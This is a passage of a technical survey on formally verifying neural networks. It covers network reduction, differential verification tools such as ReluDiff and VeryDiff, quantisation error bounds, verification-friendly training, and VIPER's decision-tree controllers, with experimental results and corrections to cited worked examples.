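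Verification time fell roughly in line with the number of neurons. But the original sigmoid network took only 0.97 seconds per image on average, and a difficult image may require several attempts. Verifying one digit, for instance, needed at least 30% of the neurons. All the tests used the team's own verifier, CORA, so they don't show how much the reduction would help the leading tools in the competition.

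### Compressing the input image

Images often contain large areas of similar colour, such as a sky or the background of a road sign. A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, so its neurons also have similar values across such an area. The common value is usually not 0 or 1, and it differs between images. In a convolutional sigmoid network, Ladner and Althoff could merge hardly any neurons when they used fixed common values, but a large share when they took the values from the neurons' limits. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers with convolutional layers, the automatic version reduced the networks to about 10% of their neurons on average.

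They also apply the method to the image itself. In front of the network, they place two layers that pass every pixel through unchanged, with a ReLU between them. The ReLU has no effect because pixel values are never negative, but it gives the method a layer of neurons to merge. For a photograph of a truck, all 3,072 pixel values, each of which could change by 0.01, fitted into 21 buckets.

On a convolutional digit classifier with sigmoid activations, this step reduced the average number of input neurons from 784 to 28. The average computing time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. The buckets depend on the image, so the program must form them again for each new image.

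### Reusing a reduced network on smaller regions

A reduced network remains valid on any subset of the region for which the program built it, because limits that hold for every input in the region also hold for those in the subset. Outside the region, a deleted neuron's value can go beyond its limits, and the bias range may then no longer cover the neuron's contribution.

This makes the method compatible with branch and bound on the input region. Ladner and Althoff reduced an ACAS Xu network once for the whole region of a query and reused the result on all the smaller boxes. In their example, 61.3% of the neurons remained, and the average time, including the reduction, fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. A new reduction for each box could remove more neurons, since its limits would be tighter, but each reduction would take time.

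Reuse also helps when a network controls a machine and the verifier has to analyse the network at every time step. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, the team took the set of states the aircraft could be in after four seconds, enlarged that set by a factor of 1.5, and built a reduced controller for it. They could use this controller in 60% of the remaining steps. In the other steps, the possible states extended outside the enlarged set, so the program went back to the original controller.

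### Producing proofs that another program can check

All these guarantees assume that the software computed the ranges correctly. In 2025, Elboher and colleagues proposed a two-part proof, one part of which would let an independent program check this for Ladner and Althoff's reductions. The checker starts with the original network, written with zero-width bias ranges. For each layer, it confirms that the new weight matrices are the old ones without the deleted neurons' rows and columns, and that the added bias range equals the deleted neurons' limits multiplied by their outgoing weights. If both hold at every step, each new network's output set contains the previous one, so the final set contains the original output.

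The checker does not have to choose neurons or search for a tolerance, so it can be much simpler than the program that reduced the network. It can also use exact arithmetic, which would be too slow for the verifier. The proposal covers only box bounds, not zonotopes.

The other half of the proof must show that the reduced network satisfies the property. Elboher and colleagues plan to use a version of Marabou that produces proofs, but Marabou requires each bias to be a single number. They suggest two ways to express a bias range such as [0.47, 0.56]. One replaces the equation for the neuron's weighted sum with two inequalities, one for each end of the range. The other adds an input variable that can take any value between 0.47 and 0.56 and connects it directly to the neuron with a weight of 1.

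The method has not yet been implemented, but an error in the paper's worked example shows why a checker would be useful. The example deletes three neurons with the limits [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and the outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5, so the range to add to the output bias is [−0.55, −0.45]. The two remaining neurons contribute −5 × [0.18, 0.22] and 1 × [1.4, 2]. The output therefore lies between −0.25 and 0.65, but the paper gives −0.05 to 0.45.

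The paper then uses this incorrect output range as the output neuron's bias in the Marabou query. With the two remaining neurons, this bias would give outputs between 0.25 and 1.55, so the example's property, that the output is never negative, would appear to hold. The correct range leaves the property undecided. A checker that recalculated the bias range and compared it with the one in the query would reject the proof.

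## Proving how far an approximate copy can differ from the original

The methods described so far simplify a network in a way that guarantees how the result relates to the original. Engineers often have a copy with no such guarantee, made by quantising the original, pruning it, or retraining it after pruning. To carry a proof from one network to the other, they need a bound ε on how much the two outputs can differ for any input in the region of interest. Finding that bound is a verification problem involving both networks.

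### How hard it is to compare two networks

Finding a violation of ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence is NP-complete, as noted earlier. Checking exact equivalence on a region is just as hard, because any verification query can be rewritten as a comparison of two networks. We can check whether f ever exceeds c on a region D by comparing the network ReLU(f(x) − c) with a copy whose last weight is 0 instead of 1, so that the copy always outputs 0. The two networks are equal on D exactly when f never exceeds c there.

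The argument still works if the copy's last weight is 0.99, because the outputs then differ by 0.01·ReLU(f(x) − c). Two networks that differ by 1% in a single weight can therefore be as hard to compare exactly as any query about f. For this pair, ε-equivalence can be easier to prove. If a rough bound shows that f(x) − c is at most 50 on the region, the outputs differ by at most 0.5, so the networks are ε-equivalent there for any ε of 0.5 or more.

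Teuber and colleagues turn a query about one network into a top-1 equivalence check between two classifiers, each with two classes. The first classifier always picks class 1, because its scores are v + 1 and v − 1 for some value v. The second has scores m and −m, where m is negative exactly when the input meets every condition for a violation. It picks class 2 only for such inputs, so the classifiers disagree somewhere exactly when the query has a counterexample.

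The activation patterns are enough to confirm quickly that two networks disagree, just as they are for a query about one network. Nobody knows of similarly short evidence that works for every pair of equivalent networks. Proving equivalence is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for proving that no counterexample exists.

### Why separate limits are useless

The direct method joins the two networks into one that outputs their difference, as in the previous section, and bounds that difference with an ordinary verifier. This is correct in principle, but most verifiers do not account for both halves receiving the same input.

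If the original computes ReLU(x) and the copy computes ReLU(0.99x), with x between −1 and 1, the copy's output is never above the original's and at most 0.01 below it. Interval arithmetic bounds the original between 0 and 1 and the copy between 0 and 0.99, so it bounds the copy minus the original only between −1 and 0.99. The lower limit comes from subtracting the original's output at x = 1 from the copy's output at x = 0.

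Zonotopes keep part of the dependence on x but still give loose bounds on the difference, −0.505 and 0.5, because each of the two unstable ReLUs adds an independent unknown and the two cannot cancel. Tracking the difference itself gives a much tighter bound. Before the ReLU, the two values differ by 0.01x, which is at most 0.01 in size. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.01.

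In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tried the direct method on the easiest possible case, a network joined to an identical copy of itself, where the difference is zero for every input. The verifier ReluVal ran for several hours without proving that the difference stayed small. DeepPoly could not prove it in any amount of time because it does not split cases. Their own tool, also called ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

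### Following the difference through the layers

ReluDiff introduced differential verification, which analyses both networks together and bounds the difference between each neuron and its counterpart. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. Each weighted sum then scales the differences from the previous layer and adds the effect of the changed weights.

The ReLU step depends on the states of both neurons. Write z for the original neuron's weighted sum, z′ for the copy's, and d for z′ − z. The difference after the ReLU is then:

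| Original neuron | Copied neuron | ReLU(z′) − ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| off | on | z′ |
| on | off | −z |
| on | on | d |
| off | unstable | ReLU(z′) |
| unstable | off | −ReLU(z) |
| on | unstable | the larger of d and −z |
| unstable | on | the smaller of d and z′ |
| unstable | unstable | somewhere between 0 and d |

For instance, suppose the original neuron is always on and the copy is unstable. If the copy is on for some input, the difference is still d. If the copy is off, it outputs 0 and the original outputs z, so the difference is −z. In both cases, the difference equals the larger of d and −z.

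In one of Paulsen and colleagues' examples, x₁ is between 4 and 6 and x₂ is between 1 and 5. One neuron computes the sum 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂, which the copy rounds to 2x₁ − 2x₂. The copy's sum is larger by 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which is between 0.5 and 1.1. Because both neurons are unstable, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and 1.1. Subtracting the neurons' separate output intervals would give −9.3 to 10. For the whole network, which has two hidden layers of two neurons, bounding each output separately gives a difference between −25.76 and 22.93. The joined network gives −21.36 to 19.13, and ReluDiff gives −0.53 to 6.81.

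The printed algorithm gives looser limits than the table when both neurons are unstable and d can have either sign. In that case it uses the copy's upper limit instead of d's upper limit, so for ReLU(x) and ReLU(0.99x) it gives a range of −0.01 to 0.99. In a footnote, the team gives the tighter upper limit, which is 0.01 here, but explains that they had not proved it when they submitted the paper.

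If the limits on the output difference are too wide, ReluDiff splits one input's range in two and repeats the analysis on each half. It splits the input that can change the difference most, which may not be the one that can change the output most. In one example, x₁ has a range of width 1.5 and x₂ a range of width 1. The original network's output changes by 1.1 per unit of x₁ and by at most 0.5 per unit of x₂, so ReluVal would split x₁. But the two networks' slopes differ by only 0.1 for x₁ and by up to 1 for x₂, so ReluDiff splits x₂.

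Paulsen and colleagues tested 842 queries on networks whose weights they had truncated from 32 to 16 bits. With a limit of 30 minutes per query, ReluDiff proved 745, ReluVal 413 and DeepPoly 322. On a digit classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, where every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels, ReluDiff proved all 100 queries in 29 seconds, while ReluVal proved 47 and took more than 26 hours. On a classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100, and the other two proved none.

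These proofs cover only the score of one chosen class, so they do not establish ε-equivalence for the whole classifier. The tolerance for the digit classifiers was also generous, at 1 for scores that typically lie between −10 and 10.

### Keeping the difference symbolic

When a neuron is unstable, ReluDiff often replaces an expression in the inputs with fixed lower and upper bounds, so later layers cannot cancel terms that depend on the same input. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) uses slanted planes instead, so the bounds on the difference after the activation still depend on the difference before it.

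NeuroDiff also uses a separate symbol for the difference at some unstable neurons. Suppose a difference e lies between 0 and 0.1 and reaches the output along two paths, with weights of 3 and −3. Interval arithmetic gives a total between −0.3 and 0.3, but the symbolic expression 3e − 3e is zero. Each new symbol adds computation, and too many can make the limits looser, so NeuroDiff adds them only for selected neurons.

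On a small network with rounded weights and inputs between −2 and 2, the limits on the output difference improved as follows:

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate symbolic limits | −21.83 | 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 | 2.56 |
| Slanted planes | −1.97 | 1.42 |
| Slanted planes and new symbols | −1.65 | 1.18 |

Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times as accurate.

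Teuber and colleagues apply the same idea to zonotopes. Their tool, VeryDiff, computes three zonotopes with shared unknowns, one each for the original, the copy and the difference between them. In six of the nine cases in the earlier table, the tool can write the new difference using existing unknowns. It needs a new unknown in the other three, where both neurons are unstable or one is unstable and the other is on.

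If both neurons are unstable and d lies between −r and r, the new difference is

d/2 + (r/2)e,

where e is a new unknown between −1 and 1. This covers every value between 0 and d, as the table requires. For ReLU(x) and ReLU(0.99x), d is −0.01x and r is 0.01, so the result is −0.005x + 0.005e. Its limits are −0.01 and 0.01, about fifty times as tight as those from two separate zonotopes.

The team compared VeryDiff with other tools on pruned copies of ACAS Xu networks and digit classifiers. The tolerance was 0.05 for ACAS Xu and 1 for the digits. NeuroDiff checks only one output, so VeryDiff did the same in that comparison:

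| Networks | Compared with | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by the other tool | Median speed-up of VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 150 | 110 | 141 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| Digits | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Digits | Marabou | 352 | 10 | 184 |
| Digits | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |

The speed-ups cover only queries that both tools solved. Teuber and colleagues warn that the speed-up of 517 may be exaggerated, because they had set α,β-CROWN to spend most of its time tightening limits on individual neurons. Every tool ran on a single processor thread with two minutes per query, although α,β-CROWN can use a graphics processor. On the digit classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples to VeryDiff's 62. The largest networks in these tests had three layers of 1,024 neurons.

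The difference zonotope raised VeryDiff's number of proofs from 23 to 352 on the digit classifier, but only from 149 to 150 on ACAS Xu. This is probably because ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so splitting the input box soon gives tight limits even when they are computed separately for each network.

### Why the winning class is harder to compare

The difference zonotope did not help with top-1 equivalence. On pruned and retrained digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved 1,433 queries without it and 1,401 with it, because computing the zonotope left less time for splitting.

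Suppose a verifier has shown that the copy changes the gap between the score for "stop sign" and the score for any other class by at most 0.5. If the original picks "stop sign", its gap is at least 0, so the copy's gap is at least −0.5, which doesn't prove that the copy picks the same class. Tightening the bound to 0.1 does not help, because the original's gap can be as small as 0.

On a small box of inputs, a verifier can prove top-1 equivalence by showing that both networks predict the same single class for every input in the box. This proof uses limits on each network's outputs, so tighter limits on the difference between those outputs add little. On a large region that contains a decision boundary, top-1 equivalence rarely holds.

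Requiring agreement only where the original is confident removes this obstacle. This is the δ-top-1 equivalence from an earlier section, where a confidence of at least δ was shown to imply a gap of at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, the gap is at least about 2.2. If the copy changes the gap by at most 0.5, at least 1.7 remains, so the class stays the same. The smaller the difference between the networks, the lower the confidence at which agreement can be guaranteed.

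To prove the property, VeryDiff solves a linear program for each pair of classes. It maximises the copy's score for the wrong class minus its score for the right one, over all inputs where the original scores the right class at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)) higher than the wrong one. If no pair has a positive maximum, the property holds.

The condition on the gap is equivalent to the condition on confidence when there are two classes, but with more classes it also admits some less confident inputs. If there are five classes and the winner leads each of the others by 2.2, its confidence can be as low as 69%, because the other four share the rest. The proof is still sound because it covers all the inputs it needs to and some extra ones, but the tool may find spurious counterexamples among the extra inputs.

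Teuber and colleagues tested the relation on classifiers that sort jets of particles from the Large Hadron Collider into five classes. These networks had between 40 and 160 hidden neurons. The team pruned 10% to 50% of the neurons from copies of the networks, trained the copies further, and ran 1,600 queries with different regions and confidence levels. VeryDiff proved 77 of them, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. VeryDiff also found counterexamples for 1,427. Some copies had accuracies below 50%, compared with about 75% for the originals, so many disagreements were to be expected.

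In one case, VeryDiff took five minutes to prove agreement at 90% confidence for a copy with 10% of its neurons pruned. Without the difference zonotope, which tracks the difference between the two networks, it had covered only 19% of the region after ten minutes.

The advantage shrinks as δ approaches 1, since the guarantee then covers few inputs and bounding each network separately is often enough. For three networks, α,β-CROWN gave a guarantee only at a confidence of 99.99999%, and VeryDiff did no better.

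Confidence-based equivalence also depends on how the original assigns confidence. If the original is rarely confident, the guarantee covers few of its ordinary inputs. Where the original is confident and wrong, an equivalent copy is wrong too. The relation is no easier to check in the worst case, since finding a violation is NP-hard. The earlier argument for membership in NP does not apply, because softmax contains exponentials that a linear program cannot represent.

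### Copies whose neurons no longer match

All these tools pair each neuron in the original with the neuron in the same position in the copy. Pruning can remove some neurons, but adding zeros in their place restores the original shape. A copy with a different number of layers has no obvious pairing, and neither does a smaller network trained from scratch to imitate the original.

Matching shapes are not enough either. An earlier section showed that reordering a layer's neurons leaves the output unchanged. The networks

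ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x)

are identical, but pairing their neurons by position compares ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, the zonotope rule then gives limits of −2 and 2 for the output difference, the same as separate intervals. Someone would have to match the neurons correctly before running the tool.

Even with the right pairing, the speed-up shrinks as the difference between the networks' weights grows. Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify grains of rice. When the total difference between the weights was below 20, the median speed-up from the difference zonotope was over 100. More pruning and more retraining each increased this difference and reduced the speed-up. The speed-up was also smaller in networks with four hidden layers than in those with two, partly because the approximations at unstable neurons accumulate. Teuber and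 colleagues suggest that anyone planning to verify equivalence make networks wider instead of deeper.

The input regions are also small. In the main digit experiments, either every pixel could change by three to six grey levels, or 15 to 24 pixels could vary freely while the rest stayed fixed. Each proof covers only one box around one image, so the copy may differ more from the original on other images.

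### Comparing one network on two inputs

Global robustness is a related problem that compares one network's outputs on two inputs. It requires that any two inputs within a small distance of each other, anywhere in a large region, produce similar outputs. The weights are now identical, but the inputs can differ, so the difference no longer starts at zero. The rules for carrying it through weighted sums and ReLUs are the same.

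*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that splits cases by whether the difference between two paired neurons is positive or negative, rather than by whether one neuron is on or off.

Suppose d, the difference before the ReLU, lies between −1 and 1. Before the split, the linear limits on the difference after the ReLU are (d − 1)/2 and (d + 1)/2, so at d = 0.5 they allow −0.25 to 0.75. After the split, the limits in the case where d is positive are 0 and d, which allow 0 to 0.5. No tighter limits are possible without knowing which neurons are on, so SABRE may be unable to settle a query even after many splits.

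Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 queries about global robustness. It solved more queries than methods that split on single neurons, and it was faster. SABRE's way of splitting could also tighten bounds on how far a copy differs from its original, because both networks use the same ReLU function, though the copy's changed weights would add a further source of difference.

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) adapt the method behind VeryDiff to global robustness. The previous confidence-based verifier handled networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. Their tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with 500 neurons in a layer or six layers of 50, and with up to 561 inputs. They also checked the core of their soundness proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

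They also weaken the robustness property. The earlier definition forbade a small change in the input from turning a confident classification into a different one, even if the network was unsure about the new class. Their definition forbids this only if the network is confident in both classifications, which suits a system that sends every uncertain case to a person.

The same weakening would make compressed copies easier to verify. With a threshold of 90%, the original and the copy confidently disagree only if they favour different classes, each by at least 2.2. Any copy that changes the gap between the two classes by less than 4.4 therefore passes, compared with 2.2 under δ-top-1 equivalence. But a user has to trust the copy's confidence as well as the original's.

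### Bounding the error from quantisation

Quantisation usually preserves the network's shape, which makes it well suited to differential verification. If it rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step s, no weight changes by more than s/2. Many quantised networks also round the values that pass between layers, and each rounding can increase the difference by at most half a step. The ReLU rules do not cover rounding, so a tool has to add a rule for it.

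QEBVerif (2023), by Zhang, Song and Sun, computes bounds on quantisation error. Teuber and colleagues describe its analysis as both sound and complete, whereas VeryDiff is only sound. However, QEBVerif is tailored to quantised networks and does not apply directly to pruned or retrained ones.

A worst-case bound on quantisation error can be far larger than the error on ordinary inputs. For example, a neuron might take 784 pixels between 0 and 1 as input and have its weights rounded to 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. These values are about 0.0078 apart, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.0039. If every weight changed by this much in the same direction, the neuron's sum for an all-white image would change by 3.1.

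A verifier that uses the actual rounded weights can prove a tighter bound. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, about half are positive, and those average about 0.002. The largest upward shift is about 0.77, for an image that is white exactly where rounding raised the weight and black everywhere else. Such an image looks like random noise. On an all-white image, positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.06.

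The bound of 0.77 is correct for the full range of pixel values, and an attacker who can set every pixel could reach it. For photographs or handwriting, it is more than ten times too high. Restricting the region to a small box around an image reduces the gap, but the proof then covers only the inputs in that box.

Teuber and colleagues did not test VeryDiff on ReluDiff's 16-bit copies. They argue that no existing equivalence tool properly accounts for the rounding while a network runs, which can be about as large as the difference the tool is measuring. A later section covers this problem and comparisons between two implementations of the same model.

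### Bounding how often the copy deviates

Instead of bounding the worst-case difference, *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses a relation called ε-γ similarity, which requires the outputs to differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the input region, measured by volume. If one copy differs from the original by more than ε on 0.5% of the region and another does so on 10%, both fail ε-equivalence, but only the first satisfies ε-γ similarity with γ = 0.99.

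Like the tools above, SimCert first analyses the two networks in step, with zeros in place of pruned neurons, and obtains linear lower and upper limits on the output difference in terms of the inputs. It then treats the inputs as random and bounds the probability that these limits go beyond −ε or ε.

For the last step, earlier probabilistic verifiers used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of each random quantity. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance and can give a tighter bound when most values lie close to the average.

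In Li and colleagues' example, x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the output difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within ε for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. The linear limits alone guarantee far more, about 78%, because the upper limit never exceeds 0.43 and the lower limit falls below −0.5 only if x is below about −0.56.

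This direct calculation is easy with only one input. With hundreds of inputs, the exact probability is much harder to compute, so an inequality is more useful. Li and colleagues report that SimCert certified larger regions than earlier methods on ACAS Xu networks and image classifiers. They present its support for pruned networks as an advance over ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, though Paulsen and Wang had already noted that NeuroDiff can handle removed neurons if their weights are set to zero.

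γ, which Li and colleagues call a confidence level, is the share of inputs on which the networks agree to within ε. SimCert's guarantee about that share is certain if the inputs follow the assumed distribution. Random testing, described in an earlier section, works for any two networks, whatever their structure, but at 95% confidence it has a 5% risk of being misled by a lucky sample. SimCert avoids this risk, but it requires networks whose neurons match, and its bound on the share can be very loose.

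## Deploying the simpler network instead of the original

An engineer can deploy the simpler network instead of the original. A proof about the simpler network then applies to the deployed system, however much the two networks differ. A bound on their difference is needed only if the original stays in use.

A simpler copy can therefore be used as evidence about the original network or deployed in its place. Using it as evidence requires a proven relation between the two networks. For a pruned copy, *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) requires a limit τ on how far the copy's scores can differ from the original's anywhere in the box around an image, and a margin above 2τ in the copy. A copy that replaces the original needs neither the limit nor the 2τ margin.

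One technique in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) deletes neurons that are on for fewer than 10% of the training images and makes neurons linear if they are off for fewer than 10%. The new network gives different outputs from the original on some inputs, so a proof about the new network doesn't apply to the original. The technique is therefore acceptable only if the new network is deployed instead, and then the main thing left to check is its accuracy.

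Accuracy on a standard test set is not enough, though, because a pruned network can match the original there and still do worse on noisy or unfamiliar images. In the census experiment described earlier, advice that worked on the original model sometimes failed on the quantised one. Engineers also have to reset any confidence threshold used to decide when a person takes over, and repeat every proof and safety test they completed for the original.

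### Training neurons to stay stable

Xiao and colleagues change the training so that the finished network has fewer unstable neurons. For each neuron, they compute lower and upper limits l and u on its weighted sum over the allowed changes to a training image, and add the penalty

−tanh(1 + lu).

Interval arithmetic gives the limits l and u. If they have the same sign, the neuron is stable, lu is positive and the penalty is close to −1. For example, limits of 1 and 3 give about −1.00. If they have opposite signs, lu is negative and the penalty can rise towards 1, so limits of −1 and 3 give 0.96. Training minimises the usual loss plus a chosen multiple of these penalties.

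The penalty depends on a neuron's scale, but whether the neuron is stable does not. A neuron with limits of −1 and 1 has a penalty of 0. Rescaling it by a factor of 0.1 leaves the network's output unchanged and the neuron unstable, but its limits become −0.1 and 0.1 and its penalty falls to −0.76. Training could therefore reduce the penalty without making the network easier to verify, but in practice the number of unstable neurons also fell. On MNIST, a strong penalty reduced that number to 16% of what it was without the penalty and made verification 65 times as fast, but lowered test accuracy by 1.00%. Weaker penalties that lowered accuracy by less than 0.50% made verification 4 to 13 times as fast.

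Sparse weights contributed even more on MNIST. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, the verifier proved a network trained on adversarial examples robust on only 19% of the first 100 test images, even with an hour per image. Penalising large weights and setting those below 0.001 to zero raised the share to 89.13%, with two minutes per image. Removing rarely switching neurons raised it to 91.58%, and adding the stability penalty raised it to 94.33%.

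The next table isolates the effect of the stability penalty. The share of images that survive a strong attack is an upper limit on the share for which the network is truly robust, and the share with a proof is a lower limit. Each cell gives the result without and then with the penalty:

| Images and largest pixel change | Test accuracy | Survive the attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94%, 98.68% | 95.12%, 95.13% | 91.58%, 94.33% |
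| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75%, 97.33% | 91.64%, 92.05% | 77.99%, 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64%, 61.12% | 51.58%, 49.92% | 45.53%, 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69%, 40.45% | 31.28%, 26.78% | 7.09%, 20.27% |

On MNIST, the penalty hardly changed the network's measured behaviour and produced more proofs. On CIFAR-10 with the larger change, the share of proofs nearly tripled, but test accuracy fell by ten percentage points. The network trained without the penalty is robust on between 7.09% and 31.28% of images, and the network trained with it is robust on between 20.27% and 26.78%. The penalty may therefore have made the network less robust, even though more images are proved robust. Xiao and colleagues attribute the extra proofs mainly to faster verification, and warn that too strong a penalty reduces what the network can learn.

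A later method avoids computing limits during training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, argue that the stability penalty is tied to one size of perturbation and that its benefit can fade when the verifier uses another. For each training image, they search the surrounding box for a second image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible, then train the network to behave alike on both. The loss is

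classification loss − β × consistency,

where β sets the weight of the second term. Consistency should ideally count the neurons that are in the same state for both images, but a count gives training no gradient to follow. They therefore measure the angle between the two lists of weighted sums in each hidden layer, and compare the output probabilities separately.

Agreement on two images doesn't prove that a neuron is stable on the whole box, but this proof isn't needed because the verifier checks the finished network. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report verification speed-ups of up to 450% on networks with up to about 2.4 million parameters, with accuracy preserved.

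### Sparsifying or pruning a trained network

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, start from a trained network and solve an optimisation problem for each layer in turn, making the weights as sparse as possible while keeping the results close to the original's on a set of validation inputs. Suppose a neuron computes 0.9x₁ + 0.02x₂, and x₂ stays between 0 and 1 in the validation data. Dropping the second weight changes the sum by at most 0.02, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows it. If x₂ reaches 10 in use, the sum changes by 0.2, which exceeds the tolerance.

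The constraints hold only on the validation inputs, so they help preserve accuracy but give no guarantee about the original network. On two medical tasks, detecting seizures and classifying heart rhythms, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% on one and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% on the other. Simply deleting the smallest weights did not make one family of their networks easier to verify, so the choice of weights matters as well as their number. Liu, Zhao and colleagues object that the optimisation takes a lot of computation and may not scale to large networks. Kaur, Xiao and Salekin, in *VeriCompress*, skip the large network and train a compressed one from scratch, with robustness guarantees and a size limit fixed in advance.

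The amount of pruning that leads to the most proofs can depend on the dataset. *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* (Le and Cao, 2026) pruned small residual networks by different amounts and ran α,β-CROWN on them. It used MNIST and a dataset from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory of images of the Martian surface with and without frost. Light pruning (40%) worked best on MNIST, while heavy pruning worked best on the Mars images. The abstract gives the useful range for Mars as 70% to 90%, although the tables stop at 80%.

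The gains were small. With pixel changes of up to 0.007, the average number of proofs per 100 MNIST images rose from 54.3 to 59.7. On the Mars images, with changes of up to 0.0003, pruning 70% raised the average from 77.3 to 82.1. At the two largest pixel changes tested on Mars, no pruned version did better than the unpruned networks.

Chance could explain the MNIST result. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), by the same two researchers, trained ten unpruned networks per dataset that differed only in their random seed. Among the MNIST networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the number of proofs had a standard deviation of 28.9. If the pruned average also comes from ten independently trained networks, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 12.5, more than twice the reported gain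 of 5.4. The Mars gain of 4.8 is more convincing, with a standard error of about 2, but choosing the best of several pruning levels after seeing the results exaggerates it. Comparing each network with its own pruned copy would be a more precise test.

A user could also train ten networks and deploy the one with the most proofs. Each proof would be valid however the user chose the network, but the advantage might not extend to other images. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and checked whether networks with many proofs on one half also had many on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images.

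### Replacing a controller with a decision tree

The replacement doesn't have to be a neural network. Earlier sections described trees that reproduce a network exactly and can become enormous. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead train a small tree to imitate a network that controls a system. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

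1. Run the current controller, at first the network itself, and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from the data that favours states where a mistake is costly.
4. Train a decision tree on the sample, and return to the first step with the tree as the controller.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in testing. It runs the tree in step 1 because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached.

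The weight of a state s in step 3 is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the total if the controller first takes action a and the network then takes over. Suppose V(s) is 20 in two states of a Pong game. In the first, the ball is far away and the worst move might reduce the total to 19.9, so the weight is 0.1. In the second, the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst move might reduce the total to 0, so the weight is 20. VIPER then samples the second state 200 times as often as the first.

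For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved the maximum score of 21. An earlier imitation method, which treats all mistakes alike, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. On a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a large tree is hard to check by hand.

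A simplified version of Pong shows why the tree is useful as a replacement for the network but not as evidence about it. The player has to keep a ball from passing a paddle at the bottom of the screen. The network, averaged over 50 runs, and a tree with 31 nodes both achieved the maximum reward. Bastani and colleagues then used the solver Z3 to check whether the tree could lose, and Z3 found a starting position near the edge from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, but the team could not tell whether it failed from others.

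One repair adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region, and another makes the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and every check took about five seconds or less. The proof doesn't cover the original network, but a user who deploys the tree instead doesn't need it to.

Some of the other proofs cover less than the deployed system. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, but Z3 proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps under a linear approximation of the physics. In Atari Pong, the tree takes the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as input instead of the screen image used by the original network, so a deployed tree would need another program to extract these values. An error in that program could make the tree act wrongly despite the proof.

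### Whether the verified network still does the job

Making networks easier to verify could push them towards the constant network in the earlier tumour example and remove the behaviour that made the original useful. How serious this is depends on the property. In their paper on random seeds, Le and Cao define robustness as the label staying the same, whether or not it is correct, so a constant network would pass every query. Xiao and colleagues count an image only if the network also labels it correctly, which limits a constant network to about 10% on ten equally common classes. "The tree never loses" is stricter still, because a controller must play well to satisfy it.

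Even a demanding property covers only part of what a user wants. The first cart-pole controllers kept the pole up in every test, but neither the network nor the tree was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the target position. To prove stability, Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree from a different controller designed for it. No comparable specification exists for recognising photographs, so a proof of robustness cannot show whether a simplified classifier has become worse at rare kinds of image, which requires separate tests on those images.

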